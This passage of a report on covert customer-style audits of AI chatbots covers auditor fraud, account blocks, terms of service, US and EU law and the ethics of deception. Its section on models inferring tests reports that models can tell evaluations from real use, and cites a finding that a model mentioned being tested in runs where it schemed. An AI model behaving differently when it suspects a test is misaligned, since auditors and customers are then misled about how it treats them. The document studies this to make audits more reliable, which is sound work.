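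Some of the auditors may secretly work for the company. In a simulation, two dishonest auditors who invented their totals, alongside 20 honest ones, made a gap of 23 points look small enough to count as fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore collect reports in rounds and give less weight to any auditor whose new figures don't fit their own earlier ones. With this safeguard, models with moderate or large gaps never passed as fair, even when 49 percent of the auditors were dishonest. Models with gaps close to the fairness limit remained hard to judge.

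The safeguard protects against corrupt auditors but doesn't stop the company from recognising honest ones. Biswas and colleagues assume that the company can't tell the auditors' questions from ordinary traffic. Spreading the questions over many organisations may make them harder to recognise, because each organisation sends fewer.

### Bot, identity and age checks

Most companies that block a test account probably don't know it belongs to an auditor. They run automatic checks to stop spam, fraud and underage use, and a new account that sends hundreds of similar messages can look like a bot. A company may also ban the account for breaking its terms of service, which is partly a legal question.

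The auditor loses some data when a service visibly blocks an account, but a silent restriction is worse. If the service slows down a suspicious account or moves it to a weaker model without saying so, the auditor may record the result as poor service to Jamal. Running a few control questions from an established account at the same time helps reveal this.

Blocks can also bias a comparison. Suppose an auditor opens 200 accounts as Greg and 200 as Jamal, and the service blocks 10 of Greg's and 30 of Jamal's before they can ask for a viewing. Of the accounts that remain, 60 percent get a tour under either name. An auditor who discards the blocked accounts will report equal treatment, while one who counts them as failures will report that Greg got a tour 57 percent of the time and Jamal 51 percent. Because the auditor assigned the names at random, the difference in blocking is unequal treatment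 unless it arose by chance. The auditor should publish both calculations, along with the number of blocks under each name.

Identity checks are harder to deal with, because a fictitious customer has no passport. If a service requires one, the auditor needs real people who use their own names, as the Instacart volunteers did. The test then has the same weakness as in-person paired testing.

Age checks complicate tests of how chatbots treat teenagers. An adult who plays a 13-year-old may not write like one, so a service that estimates age from the conversation may withhold protections that a real child would have received. The service may also restrict a matched adult account until the user proves their age. In both cases, the registered date of birth does not show which version of the product the tester used.

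### When the model infers a test

Models have become fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI beat its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models also distinguished the two kinds of prompt, with scores above 0.7. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models suspect a test without being asked and act on that suspicion. However, they cite research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought up the possibility of a test in up to a third of the runs where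 it schemed, and experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being in a test changed its safety-related behaviour. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the trend suggests that they are even better at spotting tests.

In a matched-pair audit, the danger depends on which messages arouse suspicion. A model that recognises both messages as a test may treat Greg and Jamal equally well and hide a gap that real customers experience. If it recognises only Jamal's, it may favour him. Names from famous résumé studies could reveal the test, because models have probably read about those studies in training. Using many ordinary names reduces that risk.

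Customer tests should be harder to recognise than many safety tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that some awareness of being tested comes from the task itself and may be unavoidable. Many of the dangers the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so the scenario itself is good evidence of a test. A request to view an apartment is ordinary, but a model may be more likely to recognise a test in a script where a 13-year-old moves from violent thoughts to planning an attack in four messages.

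The best evidence that realistic messages help comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as models did in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

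When Williams and colleagues started instead from WildChat, which outside auditors can also use, their forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were less accurate but still informative. That result is about misbehaviour, so it doesn't show that models are equally unlikely to suspect a test built from public conversations. Real messages also rarely come in matched pairs, and an auditor who edits them to add a name or a dialect may make them less natural.

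An auditor can check whether scripted wording affects the results by asking volunteers to put the same requests in their own words and sending both sets from similar accounts. If the chatbot fails 5 percent of the scripted requests and 15 percent of the volunteers' versions, the script has made the service look safer than it is. The model may have recognised the script, or the script's clearer wording may have been easier to answer. In either case, 15 percent is probably closer to the failure rate customers experience.

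## Is it lawful and ethical to pose as a customer?

In the United States, a tester who poses as a customer of an AI service is unlikely to commit a federal crime but will often break the company's terms of service. The company can then close the account and, in principle, sue. Companies and legislatures have given researchers little protection against account closures or lawsuits. European authorities are allowed to buy products under a cover identity, and this power appears to extend to AI systems. The ethical problems are small as long as the tester deceives only software, but they grow when a person joins the conversation.

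### What do the terms forbid?

The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, with the US version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) and with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | Users must register with "accurate and complete information" | Bans "creating fake accounts" | Users must give "correct, current, and complete" account information |
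| Automated access | Bans extracting output "automatically or programmatically" | Bans automation that ignores a page's machine-readable instructions | Bans bots and scripts, except through the API |
| Safety testing | Bans bypassing safety measures | Bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside its own testing programmes | Bans bypassing protective measures |
| Minimum age | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | Varies, and younger users need a parent's permission | 18, or higher where local law requires |
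| Sanction | May suspend access or delete the account | May suspend access or delete the whole Google Account | May suspend access without notice, and the user must cover losses from a breach |

An auditor who opens accounts for invented customers named Greg and Jamal breaks the identity rule at all three companies. So does an adult who registers as a 13-year-old. Google's sanction could do the most harm, because a tester who uses a personal account could lose years of e-mail and documents as well as access to the chatbot.

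Volunteers who type ordinary questions by hand into their own accounts appear to break none of these rules. They must send the messages themselves, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid users to let anyone else use their accounts. However, a volunteer who tries to trick Gemini into giving a harmful answer violates Google's ban on adversarial prompting. Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers to look for attempts to get around its safety protections, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

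Testing through the API is legally safer because companies built it for automated requests. OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbid customers from sending the company personal information about children under 13, but an invented 12-year-old has no personal information, so a scripted test probably complies. However, this tests the model and not the app that children use.

European users have somewhat more protection. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same main bans, but OpenAI promises to act "reasonably and objectively" before it restricts an account, and either side can take a dispute to the user's local courts. Elsewhere, OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration but can still ask a court to stop unauthorised use.

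### Could a tester face prosecution?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main American law on hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. For years, researchers worried that a website's terms defined what counted as authorised, which would mean that giving a false name to a site that required a real one could be a crime.

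Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper on platform audits had warned of legal trouble, joined other researchers in challenging the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test the sites' algorithms for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington ruled that breaking a public website's terms is not by itself a crime under the Act. It dismissed the case because the researchers' plan therefore didn't violate the Act. The ruling didn't bind other courts.

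The Supreme Court took up the same law a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had broken his department's rules by using his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Act applies to people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not to those who misuse parts they may enter. The majority warned that the government's reading could make it a crime even to use a pseudonym on Facebook.

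This reasoning favours testers, because someone who signs up as Jamal Jones and asks a chatbot about an apartment uses only the access that other customers have. But the Court left open whether a contract can close off part of a computer, or whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can do so.

The Justice Department reduced the remaining risk in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors how to use the Act. It listed "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites" among the breaches of terms of service that don't justify charges on their own. It also told prosecutors to decline cases over good-faith security research, which it defined as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw.

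The first instruction is more useful to a mystery shopper than the second, because a chatbot that gives a customer named Jamal worse answers than one named Greg doesn't have a security flaw in the usual sense. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which connects organisations with outside security testers, said of the research policy that "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

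The policy also gives nobody a right to rely on it in court, as disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, points out in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). A later administration could change the policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws.

The legal risk rises once a company has told a tester to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter from Facebook. A tester who has received such a letter should get legal advice before opening another account.

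### Why a company can still sue

Prosecutors cannot block private lawsuits. A company can sue for breach of contract whether or not the tester committed a crime, because the tester accepted the terms when opening the account. The CFAA also allows civil suits, but usually only if the company lost at least $5,000.

A dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, a firm that analysed workers' public profiles, shows that a company can lose a contract claim even if it probably didn't violate the CFAA. In April 2022, a federal appeals court found that hiQ's automated copying of public profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA. That November, a district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement through the copying and through contractors who used false accounts. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. A research group that sends a few hundred messages causes far less loss than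 a business that copies profiles in bulk, so it would probably owe much less, though it might have to pay lawyers to establish that.

Companies have also sued undercover testers for trespass or fraud. In *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), a television network had sent people with hidden cameras to pose as patients at an eye clinic. The appeals court found no trespass and compared the fake patients to restaurant critics and housing testers, who also conceal their purpose. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), reporters who had taken jobs at a supermarket chain under false pretences were held liable because employees owe a company a duty of loyalty that customers do not. The appeals court reduced the chain's damages to $2.

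Most companies that object to a test can close the tester's account instead of going to court. This is quicker, costs nothing, and can end a study that depends on continued access.

### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which tested ChatGPT by posing as three troubled teenagers, had already been sued over earlier research. X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued CCDH in July 2023 after it published reports that hate speech was spreading on the platform. X alleged that CCDH had copied posts automatically, in breach of X's terms, and had used another organisation's login to get data about X from Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. X blamed the reports for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

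X said it was suing to protect its data from unauthorised access. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that X was far more concerned about what CCDH had said than about how it had collected the data. X wanted compensation for advertisers' reactions to the reports but had not sued for defamation, which would have put the truth of the reports at issue. The judge also found that X had not alleged the kind of technological harm that a civil CFAA claim requires. X appealed.

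The decision makes it harder for a company to recover the cost of bad publicity through a contract claim, at least in California, which has a law against suits that target speech on public issues. It doesn't establish that researchers may ignore a website's terms. A company that sued only over the cost of handling the tester's messages would have a more conventional claim, though it might be too small to be worth bringing.

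### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and its stated reasons for showing them. Facebook, now Meta, demanded in October 2020 that the project stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' personal accounts and their access to its advertising data, which also interrupted their other work on the platform.

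Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had never agreed to take part. It had some reason for caution, because in the Cambridge Analytica scandal an academic's personality quiz had gathered data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz. The NYU researchers replied that the only outsiders whose details they collected were advertisers, who had paid to reach the public.

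Facebook also cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Two days later, an FTC official wrote to the company that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then conceded that the order had not forced it to close the accounts.

The privacy argument is much weaker when a tester poses as an invented customer, because the transcript contains no real person's secrets. It is stronger when volunteers share conversations from their own accounts, which may mention relatives, colleagues or patients. An auditor can address much of this concern by collecting only the replies to the test questions and letting volunteers delete anything before submitting.

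### The proposal for a safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two promises for AI companies to make, partly because of the experience of social media researchers. The *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under published rules, and to waive any terms that forbid the work. The *technical safe harbour* is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to provide an appeal, and to restore accounts closed by mistake.

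Researchers need both promises because a company that has promised not to sue them can still suspend their accounts, and a promise to keep the accounts open does not prevent a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and blocked his credit cards and e-mail addresses. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

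Several companies already offered safe harbours, but mainly for traditional security problems such as account break-ins. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. OpenAI had also argued, in its defence against a copyright suit, that *The New York Times* had in effect hacked its products to gather evidence.

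A criminal who wants help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should depend on what people do, judged afterwards, rather than on who they say they are. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose protection. For account access, they suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers on the companies' behalf, or that an independent body could review suspensions after the fact.

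For covert audits, only the second of these options works well. Vetting through a special research account would show the company which conversations are tests, so it could treat them differently. The proposal's disclosure rules have a similar drawback. Under them, researchers should report a flaw promptly and usually keep its details confidential for up to 90 days. This suits software flaws that criminals could exploit, but if an auditor reports unequal treatment of Jamal that early, the company can fix its answers to the tested questions before anyone else can check them. An auditor could still report dangerous answers at once and hold back the unused questions.

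A company's promise can't protect a tester from prosecution or from a lawsuit by another company whose software is part of the same product.

### The refused copyright exemption

Researchers also sought relief from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, one petitioner requested an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, and academics and security groups asked to widen it to all research on whether AI is trustworthy.

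The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, recommended a refusal for two reasons, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The main obstacle to the research was the companies' control of their own platforms, and an exemption would not stop a company from closing an account. The research also probably didn't break section 1201 in the first place:

- A researcher who opens a new account after a suspension still enters with a valid login. Most district courts that have considered the point don't count this as breaking a lock.
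- A program that waits between requests to stay within a usage limit is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.
- A cleverly worded prompt goes through the same filters as any other prompt, so it doesn't disable them.

The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that the Justice Department and members of Congress had written in support of legal protection. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration had also backed an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

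The refusal may still help testers, because a company that sued a tester under section 1201 would now have to argue against the Copyright Office's reading of it. But the Register said her finding on new accounts was "not an approval of this conduct". Opening a new account could still breach a contract, and it might violate the CFAA if the company had already told the tester to stay away.

The next round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) lists December 7, 2026, as the deadline for the first comments on ten groups of proposed exemptions. Any exemptions granted will take effect in October 2027. Even a successful petition for AI research would remove only the copyright risk.

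### What have companies and legislatures adopted?

In January 2026, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, the closest thing to an industry standard (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing of their AI systems and to support researchers if someone else sues them. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile to show that they have adopted it. Adoption is voluntary, and companies that dislike outside testing are less likely to sign up.

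According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept closer control. OpenAI selects outside red-teamers through an application process and commissions their work. Anthropic protects researchers who look for reportable vulnerabilities and asks them to coordinate with it before they publish. Both arrangements can find faults, but neither suits a tester whom the company must not recognise.

American legislatures have done less. In March 2024, over 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith research, and that June the Federation of American Scientists proposed that Congress protect it by law. In August 2026, disclose.io reviewed ten AI bills from seven states, including laws in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, and found that none contained a safe harbour for good-faith security research. The bills regulate large developers, so they don't make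 testing illegal either. Disclose.io focused mainly on people who use AI to test other systems, but it found that none of the bills' "good faith" clauses covered independent testing of any kind.

The EU has gone further for social media. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to publicly available data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because X's terms forbade these researchers from collecting public data themselves. X had argued nearly the opposite in its suit against CCDH. The rule does little to help researchers audit chatbots, because chatbots give their answers in private conversations.

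### Regulators under a cover identity

Public authorities can avoid many of these problems because the law can permit them to pose as customers. The FTC, for example, has sent undercover shoppers to American funeral homes for decades to check whether they disclose their prices. The Justice Department's fair housing tests work similarly.

EU law gives authorities two explicit powers to pose as customers. Under one of them, in Regulation 2017/2394, national consumer authorities can make test purchases of goods or services, using a cover identity where necessary, to find infringements and obtain evidence. The regulation covers a list of consumer laws, including the ban on misleading commercial practices. An authority could therefore pose as a shopper to check whether a shop's chatbot gives false information about refunds, even if the chatbot breaks no AI-specific rule.

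The other power belongs to market-surveillance authorities, which check that products are safe and legal. Regulation 2019/1020 lets them acquire samples of products under a cover identity, then inspect and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 of the AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems and lets authorities use this power remotely. An official could presumably open an account on a hiring tool from an office, although a company might contest this because "acquiring a sample" describes a physical product better than an online service.

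For services such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the product, the Commission's AI Office has the powers of a market-surveillance authority. It can also evaluate general-purpose models openly, by requiring the company to give it access. A regulator has reason to use both methods, because this access allows deeper tests and posing as a customer shows what customers get.

A cover identity helps an official only if there is a rule to enforce. The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities because of their age and are likely to cause significant harm, so an official could pose as a child to look for evidence of such exploitation. The Act lists recruitment software as a high-risk use but not leasing chatbots, so an authority that suspected a leasing chatbot of racial discrimination would have to rely mainly on equality law.

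No authority appears to have announced using either cover-identity power on an AI service, but the Commission has used mystery shopping against the online marketplace Temu. In July 2025 it reported that shoppers there were very likely to find illegal products, such as unsafe baby toys, and cited the exercise as evidence. Regulators can also test chatbots without any special power. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, examined nine companion and mental-health apps for a February 2025 report.

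### Deceiving software and deceiving people

Researchers normally ask people for consent before studying them, but they can't do so in a correspondence audit, because a landlord who knows about the test will answer an applicant named Jamal politely. US rules for federally supported research allow an ethics board to waive consent if the risk to the subjects is minimal, the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare. A chatbot is not a human subject under these rules, so a board may decide that a chatbot audit doesn't need its review.

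Audits can leave people unprotected when an ethics board decides that no human subjects are involved. In 2021, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities e-mailed website operators under invented names to ask how they handled requests for personal data. The messages mentioned a legal deadline, and some owners of small websites feared a lawsuit and paid for legal advice. Princeton's ethics board had decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The researchers stopped the study and apologised. An auditor who writes to a small landlord's chatbot should avoid legal threats, because the landlord may read the transcript.

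Tests also take up employees' time. If recruiters had spent one minute on each of the 83,643 applications that Kline and colleagues sent to large American companies, the total would have been about 1,400 hours. A chatbot audit usually takes far less. If an auditor runs 270 matched pairs of conversations, and one conversation in ten passes to an employee for six minutes, the audit takes 5.4 hours of staff time. That is a small burden for evidence about a service that thousands of renters use, but it is most of a working day for a landlord with one employee.

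The auditor can take up less of employees' time by ending the conversation politely when a person takes over. The auditor can still record the handover as an outcome, because if the chatbot passes Greg to an employee more often than it passes Jamal, that is itself a difference in treatment. Testers should also immediately cancel any viewing they book, so that a real renter can have the slot. *Fairness Is Not Enough* avoided these problems by submitting invented résumés to AI platforms rather than employers, but such a test can't show what an employer would do.

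False crisis alerts are more serious. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that trained staff would review signs of acute distress in teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and might alert the parent. It also said it might contact the authorities if a young user was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. An auditor who convincingly poses as a suicidal 14-year-old could therefore take a reviewer away from a real child or cause the police to visit someone's home.

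Testers can link the test account to a "parent" account that a colleague watches, but must not attach a stranger's phone number or address. They should decide beforehand who will answer if the company calls, and tell any human reviewer at once that nobody is in danger. They can check the number of a recommended crisis line in a public directory without calling it. If the team can't prevent a false alarm, it should use a milder script or arrange the test with the company, even though the test will then no longer be covert.

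Invented applicants can also harm real people who share their details. An e-mail address made of a common first and last name at a popular provider almost certainly belongs to somebody, who may then receive rejections for jobs they never applied for. The harm could last longer if the software stores data by e-mail address. Humantic AI, the personality-prediction product described earlier, kept reusing the score it had linked to an address, so an invented résumé might have affected how it scored the address's real owner. Auditors should use addresses on a domain they control or, if they need no reply, on a domain such as example.com, which internet authorities reserve for examples.

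Some people object to the deception itself, however little harm it does. If fake customers became common, landlords might also take real inquiries less seriously, and companies might demand identity documents from everyone, which would be hardest on people who don't have them. These are good reasons to send no more messages than the statistics require and to use volunteers' real accounts when those are enough, but they are weaker reasons not to test at all. A company that offers its chatbot to the public has already agreed to answer strangers, and a customer who is quietly treated worse than others has no other way to find out.
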